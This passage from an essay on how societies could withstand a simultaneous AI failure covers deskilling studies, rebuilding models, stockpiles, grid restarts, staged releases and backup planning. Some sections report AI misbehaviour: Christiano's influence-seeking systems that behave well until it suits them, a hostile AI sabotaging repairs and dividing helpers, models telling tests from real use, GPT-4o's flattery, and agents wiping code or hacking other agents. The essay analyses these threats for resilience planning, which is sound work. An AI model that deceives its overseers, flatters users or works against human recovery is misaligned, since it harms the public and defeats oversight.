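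A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This is easier to record than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory test.

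| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But the trial was small and could have missed a real effect. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to a detection rate of roughly 23 percent, which would be a fall of five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase.

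The two studies also tested doctors under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their performance without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear after the software is gone. If so, the Polish result is a guide to the first weeks of an AI failure, and the Norwegian result is a guide to the months after.

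Other results are encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) studied six doctors in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced. However, doctors also improve with time, which could hide a loss of skill.

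Even the Polish doctors kept about 79 percent of their earlier detection rate, which as a value of m in the formula above is far better than the 10 percent in the worst rows of the table. However, spotting growths is a small part of one job, and the doctors kept doing the rest of it. The studies provide little evidence about what happens to people who hand over a whole task for ten years.

A profession can also lose its skills without any member forgetting anything. Suppose careers last 30 years, members' ages are evenly spread, and the profession stops training newcomers because everyone expects AI to take over. A third of the skilled people will have retired after ten years, and two-thirds after twenty. The anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would work like this, and studies that retest the same doctors a few months later can't detect it.

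*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people whose own abilities change as they use AI. Human ability falls most steeply when AI capability reaches about 0.85 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The simulation assumes that present systems can do about 70 percent of professional cognitive tasks. Every set of parameters tested produced a threshold, but this is weak evidence about real people because the threshold follows from the form of the equations. The simulation shows how gradual improvement in AI could cause a sudden loss of human skill, if people behave as it assumes.

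### Can people adapt as fast as their dependence grows?

Societies usually have time to adjust to a new technology, and they learn from small failures where it is unsafe. Jackson lists recent incidents in which AI agents wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information or hacked other agents. He suggests that damage at this scale may be a sign that adopters are learning. Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, expected that several major failures would make people distrustful and slow the spread of AI. On this view, people come to depend on AI only as fast as it becomes reliable.

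According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, such accounts also tend to assume that AI keeps improving without interruption. A bad enough accident would interrupt that improvement.

Competition discourages this kind of caution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company must spend 2 percent of its revenue each year to keep its staff able to work without AI, and that once in fifty years an outage costs an unprepared company half a year's revenue. The outage costs 1 percent a year on average, so the company saves money by letting the skills go. If the same outage also costs its customers an amount equal to a full year of the company's revenue, the total average cost is 3 percent a year, and the skills would have been worth keeping. A whole economy can become dependent on AI this way without anyone acting maliciously.

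In an essay for the research organisation RAND, Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal cost of business. He argues that companies and countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better could overtake the early adopters. His argument holds if accidents are frequent and whoever causes them bears the costs. But preparing for a rare failure that hits everyone at once gives a company no advantage over its rivals until the failure happens. In the Deloitte survey, only one company in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

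Handling small failures well could also make people complacent. Christiano warned that if developers fix every minor problem promptly, society may get no medium-sized failure as a warning before a very large one. This is a problem for the view that people will adapt, because adaptation depends on accidents big enough to notice and small enough to survive.

### Could engineers restore the AI?

An AI failure would have one large advantage over a hurricane, because roads, factories and power stations would mostly still be standing. After a bad update, a company might restore the previous version within hours. Engineers could repair this kind of fault unless they had lost a great deal of skill. Many now use AI to write code, but most senior engineers learned to program without it.

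Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a society may keep its equipment, knowledge and experts and still lose the ability to bring them together. Backups that look separate may also depend on the same communications or suppliers. For example, a hospital may keep paper forms as a backup, but the forms won't get patients their medicine if the pharmacy runs its stockroom with the AI that has failed.

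Switching a system off may not be enough either. Sienicki and Sienicki consider this a good safeguard when people know which machines are at fault and can stop them without causing a worse problem. Switching off is harder if the trouble spreads across several organisations, or if hospitals and power companies need the same systems to keep running.

Restoring an older version works well against a faulty update but badly against the systems Christiano describes, which behaved well last year because doing so served their goals at the time. Last year's copy may have the same goals, so reinstalling it could bring back the cause of the failure. Engineers would need a version from before the problem arose, or a different kind of model, and they may not know when the problem arose.

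Rival models could help if they fail on different occasions. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano expected people to be able to build AIs that help defend them against other AIs, at least for a long time. In the essay, he is less hopeful about the longer term. If AI systems become more capable than people, the defences have to be automated too, and the training that produced influence-seeking in the attackers may also produce it in the defenders.

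Dung and Mai similarly argue that combining several AI safety techniques gives less protection if the same condition can defeat more than one of them. If rival companies train their models in similar ways, their models might go wrong under the same conditions. Nobody knows how much those conditions overlap. The tests of shared errors used exam questions and résumés, which give little evidence about models' goals.

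### Would places with little AI be able to help?

At least 700 million people, roughly one in twelve, use leading AI systems every week (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, International AI Safety Report, 2026). More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A failure that stopped every AI system in 2026 would leave the daily work of billions of people largely unchanged.

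Whether countries that use little AI could help depends on what the stricken places lack. They could send food, manufactured goods and perhaps people who still do work that others have delegated to AI, such as translators, accountants and nurses. Language and licensing would limit this, and there might be too few of them to meet the need. These countries would be less help in repairing the AI. According to *Expert Assessment*, a handful of companies, mostly in high-income countries, control the main models, so the engineers and computers are largely in the countries that would be hit.

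Even a little help can matter when the damage is deep. In the rebuilding model with decay, one intact region out of ten was enough to turn decline into recovery.

Those adoption figures count people who use AI, so they may be a poor measure of how much a country's institutions rely on it. A country where few people have tried a chatbot may still use payment, shipping or cloud services from abroad that depend on AI. Conversely, if half the population uses a chatbot to write emails, the country could lose it without much damage. The useful figure here would be the share of each country's essential services that could run for a month without AI.

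The gap may not last, because countries that come late to AI may adopt it faster, with mature products and fewer old systems to fall back on. But some governments might choose to keep their own models and staff. Carl Shulman, replying to Christiano, imagined that AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI assistants and robot army stayed under human control, though he thought an outcome at one extreme or the other was more likely. In his scenario Japan would still be functioning, but it might be too busy defending itself to send much aid.

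### A hostile system that also attacks the helpers

A storm does its damage and leaves, but a hostile AI system could keep undoing repairs. The rebuilding model can include this. Let d be the fraction of the working economy that the system ruins each week, with r for home repair capacity and a for outside aid, as before:

dF/dt = (rF² + a)(1 − F) − dF

Without outside aid, the economy F grows only while rF(1 − F) is larger than d. Since F(1 − F) is never more than a quarter, and r is 0.1, sabotage of more than 2.5 percent a week eventually ruins even an undamaged economy. With outside aid at the earlier generous rate, the economy still settles at about 76 percent when sabotage is 5 percent a week. To hold it at half its normal size, the system would have to ruin 12.5 percent a week, five times what it needs to defeat a region without aid.

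This makes precise how a hostile system needs less power when nobody can help. It also suggests that such a system would gain a lot by stopping the helpers first, for instance by cutting communications or setting governments against each other. Christiano made a related point in reply to Shulman. He thought failure would probably come before any robot army could defeat a united humanity, because things could go wrong more easily than through a clean war. Division would give hostile systems an opening long before they were strong enough to defeat everyone.

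The calculation assumes that sabotage continues at a steady rate, but d would fall if people found and disconnected the machines responsible. The attacking AI system would also need electricity, hardware and repairs. If those still depend on people, a failing economy would eventually weaken the attacker too. This defence is strongest while few robots can maintain power stations and data centres, and it disappears if machines can do all of that work.

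### When slow recovery becomes permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki separate the claim that recovery would take years from the claim that it would never come. Many accounts of AI catastrophe move quickly from the first to the second. But a society's failure to recover by some date doesn't show that it never will, so anyone claiming permanent loss has to explain what would rule out every realistic path to recovery.

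Lost skill and heavy dependence don't seem to be enough by themselves to cause permanent loss. In the worst row of the table above, people rebuild without AI in about a year and a half. In the model, even a region that keeps only one percent of its linked industries recovers after twenty years. Permanent loss needs something that keeps working against recovery, such as decay that happens faster than repair or a hostile system that people can't remove. Christiano similarly thinks the main difference between his scenario and a normal accident is that the influence-seeking systems are still there afterwards.

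Sienicki and Sienicki put this into a formula. The chance of a catastrophe that leads to permanent loss is

p × (1 − Q)

where p is the chance that the catastrophe happens and Q is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if it does. Permanent loss without any catastrophe, as in gradual disempowerment, has to be added separately. They give no values for p or Q.

Under the formula, precautions can make the world safer and still lower Q, so how well society recovers can be a misleading measure of safety. Suppose that, without precautions, 100 possible AI disasters would include 90 that people could recover from and 10 that they couldn't. If precautions prevent 80 of the recoverable disasters and 2 of the others, 18 are left, and Q falls from 90 percent to 56 percent. There are now 8 unrecoverable disasters instead of 10, but any disaster that still happens is more likely to be unrecoverable.

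### Which features of the pandemic and the solar storm carry over

A correlated AI failure would leave most equipment intact, as the pandemic did. Like a solar storm, it would reach many regions too quickly for them to take turns helping each other. A hostile AI system would be unlike either the pandemic or a solar storm.

| | Pandemic of 2020 | Severe solar storm | Correlated AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
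| Places hit | Every country | Much of a continent or more, least near the equator | Wherever people rely on the affected systems |
| Time between regions | Weeks or months | Minutes to hours | Possibly none |
| Equipment | Intact | Some large transformers ruined | Mostly intact, unless a hostile system damages it |
| Scarcest help | Nurses and masks | Large transformers | People who can work without AI, and software they can trust |
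| Time to get more of it | Months for masks, years for nurses | Years | Hours or days to copy a working fix, months or years for skills |
| Does the cause resist repair? | No | No | Only if the systems are hostile |

Because software is easy to copy, regions would also help each other differently after the first one recovers. When Portugal's grid drew on Spain's, the line could carry only so much power, and a country with sixty spare transformers can't supply a hundred. But the first laboratory to get a trustworthy model running could send it to every country that still had working computers and a way to receive it, without giving up its own copy. One such laboratory could be enough if other countries had reason to believe its model was safe.

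## What can take the place of outside help?

Most substitutes for outside help are slack, things a place keeps or practises but doesn't need in an ordinary week. Each helps with some simultaneous failures but not others. A warehouse of masks is useful in a pandemic but not in a blackout, and a power station that can restart by itself can't repair a burnt-out transformer. The evidence is best for stockpiles, because auditors have checked what they held, what they cost and whether the goods arrived.

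### The American stockpile before and after 2020

A stockpile can take the place of outside help when people buy goods before a disaster, while factories are working, and store them for a time when nobody can send any. The United States set up its Strategic National Stockpile in the late 1990s, and for years officials planned mainly for chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

Between 11 and 24 March 2020, staff at the US Strategic National Stockpile shipped 90 percent of its goods that were useful against COVID-19, including about 12 million N95 respirators and 5 million gowns, according to *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General. The auditors found that the staff had followed their procedures well but had too little to send.

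During the pandemic, officials set a goal of holding 90 days' supply of the main items. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* lists the goals and the stocks. Dividing each stock by one-ninetieth of its goal gives the number of days it would have lasted at the rate of use the goal implies.

| Item | Days of supply, December 2019 | Days of supply, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves | 0.3 | 86 |
| N95 respirators | 4 | 188 |
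| Surgical and similar masks | 7 | 93 |
| Gowns and coveralls | 2 | 27 |
| Eye protection and face shields | 29 | 98 |

A stockpile has to last until new goods arrive. The health department placed its first bulk order for N95 respirators on 12 March 2020, and Fortune (2020) reported that large deliveries would not begin until the end of April. A 90-day stock could have covered that wait of about seven weeks, which was far too long for a four-day stock.

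The stock was small because officials prioritised goods that nobody sells commercially. Anthrax and smallpox products accounted for about three-quarters of spending on medical products from 2015 to 2021. From 2015 to 2019, the department made no purchases of protective equipment worth more than $1 million, and most of what it held dated from the 2009 influenza pandemic. The planners had also prepared for influenza, which they expected doctors to diagnose from symptoms, so the stockpile held no test supplies.

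The government then spent $6.1 billion in two years on supplies for the stockpile, compared with $3.6 billion on all purchases and operations from 2015 to 2020. By September 2026 ASPR, the federal agency that runs the stockpile, was again giving priority to specialised medicines and encouraging states to build their own stocks, as its *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. In a disaster that hits every state in the same week, fifty state stocks can do as well as one national stock of the same total size. They do worse when waves of illness arrive at different times, because a national manager can move goods to the places that need them first.

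States may also need more guidance to run these stocks. GAO found in 2024 that officials had not updated the main federal guidance document in ten years, and that it didn't reflect which agency now runs the stockpile.

The government has also begun to store drug ingredients. Officials cancelled a first attempt in 2022 with no ingredients in stock, and put the first ingredients into a new reserve at the end of 2025, according to ASPR's *Strengthening America's Pharmaceutical Supply Chain* (2026). Such a reserve can replace lost imports only while the American factories that turn the ingredients into medicine are still running.

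### What it costs to keep a full warehouse

Stored goods cost money to maintain. The American stockpile has about 158,000 ventilators, which need servicing once or twice a year. Officials estimated that a contract to store, repair and deliver them would cost $111 million a year, or about $700 per machine, whether or not anyone uses it. In recent years, about a third of the stockpile's spending went to storage and other costs besides the products.

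Stockpiled goods also expire. Hospitals could prevent much of this waste by using the oldest stock first, but if an item keeps for L years and they use U of them in a normal year, they can use up a stock of at most U × L in time. For example, if they use 40 million respirators a year and each keeps for five years, they can turn over a stock of 200 million without waste. With a stock of 600 million, 120 million reach their expiry date each year, and at least 80 million of those are thrown away.

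American officials told GAO that the law didn't allow them to rotate goods by selling them. They had asked for the power to sell old stock and spend the money on replacements.

Stockpiling can be expensive. The managers of Canada's public health emergency stockpile wrote off supplies worth 331 million Canadian dollars in the year to March 2026 and distributed 27 million dollars' worth, according to Rebel News' *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies* (2026). Rebel News is a right-wing outlet critical of the government, but it takes the figures from an official audit, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (2026). The stockpile had 162.5 million N95 respirators against a target of six million, and 1,200 face shields against a target of one million.

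Like insurance, a stockpile can be worth having even if it goes unused, so the write-off doesn't by itself prove that Canada was wrong to keep one. But the country held 27 times as many respirators as its own planners wanted. It also lost more than 20 million dollars' worth of medicines, partly because staff had not maintained the freezers, a problem that reviewers had pointed out in 2022 and 2023.

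### Europe's reserve of last resort

The European Union created a reserve called rescEU in 2019, after the forest fires of 2017. It includes firefighting aircraft, field hospitals, shelters, generators and medical supplies, which the EU pays for and 23 countries host. A country hit by a disaster first uses its own resources, then offers from other countries and equipment they have pledged to a common pool, and finally rescEU.

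Unlike a state in EMAC, a country that hosts rescEU equipment must send it when nothing else is available, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism's rescEU reserve* (2026). This partly overcomes the reluctance to lend that limited mutual aid in 2020.

All six deployments of firefighting aircraft that the auditors examined met their deadlines of 3 or 24 hours. When fires spread across Portugal in September 2024, France, Spain and Italy sent eight planes, six of them from rescEU. All three generator shipments that the auditors checked missed their 12-hour deadline because the receiving country had not supplied all the delivery details. A clerical error in a stock register also held back three of 100 generators for two weeks.

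From 2022 to 2024 the EU turned down 18 of 225 requests for help, some of them when the aircraft were already at other fires. The auditors considered the refusals justified, and 13 of the 18 requests came from countries outside the scheme, so a shortage of equipment explains only some of the refusals.

A fire season that is bad across the whole Mediterranean would be a harder test. The planners recommended basing most of the new amphibious planes in Greece, Spain, France, Croatia and Italy, where the same heatwave could start fires in all five. The EU also could not buy more planes quickly, because the manufacturer had stopped making them and needed an order of at least 20 to restart production. Negotiations lasted more than two years, and the planes ordered in 2024 should arrive in 2029 and 2030.

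The EU also planned the purchases better than the upkeep. Much of the money came from a temporary pandemic recovery fund, and most projects budgeted for maintenance only until September 2026. One country estimated that its medical and chemical-protection stocks would need €10 million for storage alone, or up to €68 million for full maintenance, including replacing expired goods. By March 2026 the EU had extended the projects to the end of 2028 but had not settled who would pay. Anti-fraud investigators also recommended recovering €91 million of a €114 million generator budget, and the generators in the warehouses can't leave while national investigations continue.

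### Restarting power without a neighbour

A region can restart its own electricity without a live grid next door if it has a black-start plant, often a hydroelectric station. A battery or small diesel engine powers the plant's pumps and controls. The plant then energises one line, and operators connect customers in small blocks, because too large a block would slow the turbine and stop it again. They use this live section to start the next power station. When two live sections meet, operators match their frequency and timing before joining them.

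Power plants designed to start without the grid don't always do so, as Portugal and several Spanish regions found in 2025. If each plant worked seven times out of ten, a region with one plant would have a 30 percent chance of staying dark until outside help arrived. With three plants, the chance would be 2.7 percent if their failures were independent. If all three used the same control software, and it failed once in twenty attempts, the chance would rise to about 7 percent. Regular full tests, in which engineers disconnect a plant and restart it without the grid, are the best way to find such faults, but they cost money and take the plant out of service.

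Some sections of a grid can also run alone, even one as small as a single hospital with a generator. A section needs enough generating capacity of its own to do this, and that capacity may sit idle for most of the year because imported power is cheaper.

A backup generator also needs fuel, and fuel deliveries are another form of outside help. Suppose 200 hospitals each have enough diesel for three days and share a supplier whose 20 lorries can each refill two hospitals a day. If a storm blacks out 30 of the hospitals, the supplier can refill them all within a day. If all 200 lose power at once, the lorries reach 120 in three days and the other 80 run out. A plan that works for a hospital in a local blackout may therefore fail when every hospital needs fuel at the same time.

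### Keeping something different

A backup is most useful when it doesn't share the original's weaknesses, because otherwise both can fail at once. ASPR (2026) warns drug makers that an extra production line at the same site may face the same flood or power cut, and recommends arrangements with other sites or other manufacturers. The agency has written such measures into federal manufacturing contracts. It also tracks which factories elsewhere depend on ingredients from a threatened area, because a distant factory is little use as a backup if its ingredients come from that area.

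No single difference protects against everything.

| What differs | Failures it covers | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Floods, storms, local power cuts | A shared supplier, a worldwide software fault |
| Supplier | One company's faulty update or bankruptcy | A part or cloud service that both companies use |
| Version, such as last year's software | A fault in the newest release | A fault that the old version already had |
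| Connection, such as a copy kept offline | Malware and overload that spread through the network | The loss of anything that has to come from outside |

Maersk survived NotPetya because a power cut had disconnected one of its servers. A company can do the same on purpose by copying its essential data to a disk every week and unplugging the disk. The disk is cheap, but the copy is on average half a week old when a disaster happens, so staff have to re-enter the missing days' data by hand.

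The idea of islands as refuges from a global catastrophe applies the same principle to whole countries. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020 and stopped the local spread of COVID-19 for months at a time. Its isolation would protect it much less from a collapse in trade, because it has imported its petrol and diesel since its only refinery closed in 2022.

An island refuge could also do little to repair the rest of the world directly. In the rebuilding model, one intact region in ten could help the others rebuild, but New Zealand has only about one in 1,500 of the world's people. It could help most by supplying things that are easy to multiply or copy, such as seed, technical knowledge and software.

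### Releasing changes in stages

A faulty update that reaches everyone at once leaves no unaffected group to help the others. If a company sends each update to one percent of machines first and waits before widening the release, problems arrive in stages, like the staggered waves that let states help each other in the pandemic. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike said it would release the kind of file that caused it in stages and give customers more control over when they received it. If only one percent of the 8.5 million machines had crashed, technicians would have had to repair 85,000. At 15 minutes each, that is about 21,000 hours of work instead of 2.1 million.

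Releasing an update in stages works only if the fault appears before the release widens. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers immediately, so waiting even an hour between stages would have exposed the fault. The fix that led to the Microsoft outage of 2026 ran for more than three months without trouble, and very few companies would wait that long between stages.

A fault that affects few users is also easy to miss. If a fault has a one in 10,000 chance of affecting each user per day, a one-day trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A company that wants a 95 percent chance needs about 30,000 user-days, such as 3,000 people for ten days, and somebody has to recognise the fault when it appears.

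Faults in AI models are difficult to catch because they may look like ordinary answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company had first tried the update on a small share of users, and the results had looked good. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so some dangerous abilities could go unnoticed until release. A staged release helps because it involves real users, but a model that behaved well until it was widespread would pass every stage.

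Staging also delays security fixes for the last customers to receive them, while attackers already know about the vulnerability. And it works only for changes that somebody chooses to release. It can't protect against a solar storm, and a government order like the one that suspended Fable 5 can take effect everywhere on the same day.

### Fallbacks and drills

An older way of working can take the place of a failed system, but only at the speed people can work. Suppose a hospital laboratory receives 100 orders an hour and can process 60 an hour on paper or 120 by computer. After a 24-hour outage, 960 orders are waiting. The computers then clear the backlog at 20 an hour, which takes 48 hours, so the disruption lasts three times as long as the outage. Without any paper procedure, the backlog would be 2,400 orders and would take five days to clear, so even a slow fallback cuts the clearing time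 by more than half. These numbers are invented, but staff can measure their own speed in a drill.

A fallback can depend on things that fail along with the main system. A shop can accept cash when card payments stop, provided its customers have some. If card payments fail across the country, people will all go to cash machines at once, and the machines need power, a network and vans to refill them.

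Practice matters because people forget procedures they never use. Airline pilots practise engine failures in simulators, usually about every six months, and can crash without harming anyone. Hospitals have to hold many of their drills around real patients, which makes the drills costlier. According to Greer, New York's fire department had rarely asked other departments for help before 11 September 2001 and had no formal method for doing so. Tens of thousands of helpers then arrived and overwhelmed the organisers. California, by contrast, had revised its mutual-aid system after the 1989 earthquake near San Francisco, and officials activated it immediately when an earthquake hit Los Angeles in 1994.

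A drill can also identify a problem that nobody then fixes. In August 2019 the American health department ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic. It showed that manufacturers wouldn't be able to meet demand, that countries would keep supplies for their own citizens, and that the United States would struggle to restock because it relied on foreign factories. All three happened within months. ASPR issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, the same month the country reported its first COVID-19 cases. That left little time to act on the report, but officials had known about the dependence on foreign factories for about a decade.

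### Agreeing beforehand who goes without

When every region asks for help at once, someone has to decide who gets it, and people accept a rule for this more easily before they know whether it will favour them. Suppose two states with equal populations share 1,000 ventilators, and one needs 800 and the other 200. Dividing by population gives each state 500, so one is 300 short while the other has 300 it doesn't need. Dividing by requests gives both states a reason to exaggerate their needs, as many states did in 2020. Dividing by measured need gives the best result but requires figures that both states trust.

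The American stockpile's influenza plan divided supplies by population and sent them in three shipments. This ignored where the virus was worst, but staff could start without waiting for data. A sensible compromise would release a first share by population and the rest by verified use, and would require states to return machines after their outbreaks peak. Such rules take little effort to write, but they fail if governments ignore them under pressure, or if communications are down and nobody can report what they need.

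Greer recommends that states add terms for pandemics to their mutual-aid agreements in advance, covering costs and duties. A state that lends nurses might, for example, require the borrowing state to mandate masks and social distancing. He wants clear terms partly to stop politicians from using aid as a reward or punishment. But a governor who dislikes a neighbouring state could still deny it aid by insisting on a condition it is sure to refuse.

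Computing power would need similar rules. If one of three large AI providers stopped, the other two might not have room for all its customers and would then have to choose between a hospital's records system and a customer planning a holiday. A hospital could pay for priority in its contract, but it couldn't rely on that promise if the provider had sold priority to more customers than it could serve during an outage.

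### Plans for losing AI

Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how developers plan to manage risks as they build more capable models. A hospital that wants to know how it would work without a model needs its own plan.

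The clearest legal duty to have a fallback comes from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which isn't specifically about AI. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their continuity plans and to prepare exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions. A bank that relies on a rented AI model for such a function would probably have to show how it would manage without the model.

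An exit plan that works for one bank may fail if fifty banks use it at once. If all fifty rely on provider A and plan to move to provider B, a failure at A would send them all to B on the same day. A regulator who reads the plans one at a time would approve each of them. To see the problem, the regulator has to add up the capacity that the plans call for and ask provider B how much it has to spare. Power grid planners do the same when they check whether neighbours could send the electricity that everyone is counting on.

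A company would learn more from a drill than from a plan. It could switch off its AI tools for a day and measure how much of the work its staff complete. This would directly estimate m in the earlier formula, the share of AI's work that people can take over. If output fell by half on each drill day, four drills a year would reduce annual production by about 0.8 percent. A day is too short to show the effects of fatigue or a growing backlog, but the company would at least find tasks that nobody remembers how to do.

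Jackson expects AI accidents to become routine, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, with little spare time or capacity for catching errors. Jackson suggests preparing at every level, from individuals to national government, as countries did for civil defence and after the attacks of 2001. Jackson argues by analogy and doesn't measure how much any particular preparation would reduce the damage.

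### Why nobody keeps enough

Before 2020, almost every American institution that might have stored masks had a reason to leave the job to another. Hospitals kept small stocks because suppliers delivered just in time. States kept no stockpiles and expected to draw on the national one. The national stockpile's managers left masks largely to the market because hospitals could normally buy them there. That market depended on factories abroad. Each decision was reasonable on its own and saved money, but together they left the country with a few days' supply.

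Shared benefits make this worse. Suppose a spare ventilator costs $700 a year to keep and prevents $3,000 of harm in an average year if ten states lend it to whichever needs it most. (The $3,000 is invented.) Together the states gain $2,300 a year. But a state that buys the ventilator alone can expect only a tenth of the benefit, or $300, so it doesn't buy it. Each state would prefer the others to pay. The same reasoning applies to a company that maintains a second software system that also benefits its customers and rivals.

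If every state is hit at once and nobody lends, a state should have a stronger incentive to buy ventilators because it gets their whole benefit. But states also expect the federal government to rescue them, and a governor who pays for storage this year may leave the credit to a successor. Suppliers have similar reasons to hold back. A manufacturer that keeps idle machines for a rare emergency might hope to recover the cost through high prices, but governments tend to cap prices or take priority over other buyers when one happens.

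Spending therefore tends to follow the last disaster. Officials bought masks after 2009, neglected them for a decade, and then bought billions of dollars' worth in two years. If they all buy in the same months, the goods also expire in the same months.

### When slack costs more than it saves

Spare capacity is worth buying when

p × L × e > c

where p is the yearly chance of the event, L the loss it would cause, e the share of that loss which the spare capacity prevents, and c its yearly cost. A stockpile that costs $100 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of damage pays for itself if the event comes more often than once in twenty years. For rarer events, the money might save more lives in ordinary hospitals. The chance is often the least certain term. Estimates for a solar storm like that of 1859 run from 0.3 percent to more than 8 percent per decade, and a careful planner could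 reach opposite conclusions from the two ends of that range.

Backups can also cause problems. Microsoft's second gateway system let Teams move its traffic shortly before the 2026 outage, and the extra load helped bring down the email servers. A second system gives engineers more software to update, gives attackers more ways in, and divides staff expertise between the two.

Suppose that a bank's only AI provider is down for 20 hours a year, and each hour costs the bank $10,000. A second provider would cover 18 of those hours, but faults that the providers share would take both down for the other two. The equipment that switches between them would also cause five hours of new downtime. The bank would therefore avoid 13 hours of downtime a year, worth $130,000. If the second contract costs $200,000 a year, the bank is better off with one provider.

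If the bank also expects to lose its main provider for a whole month once in fifty years, the second contract becomes worth having, because that outage would cost $7.2 million, or $144,000 a year on average. But the contract helps only if whatever stops the first provider for a month does not also stop the second, and the bank's record of short, ordinary outages gives it little evidence about that.
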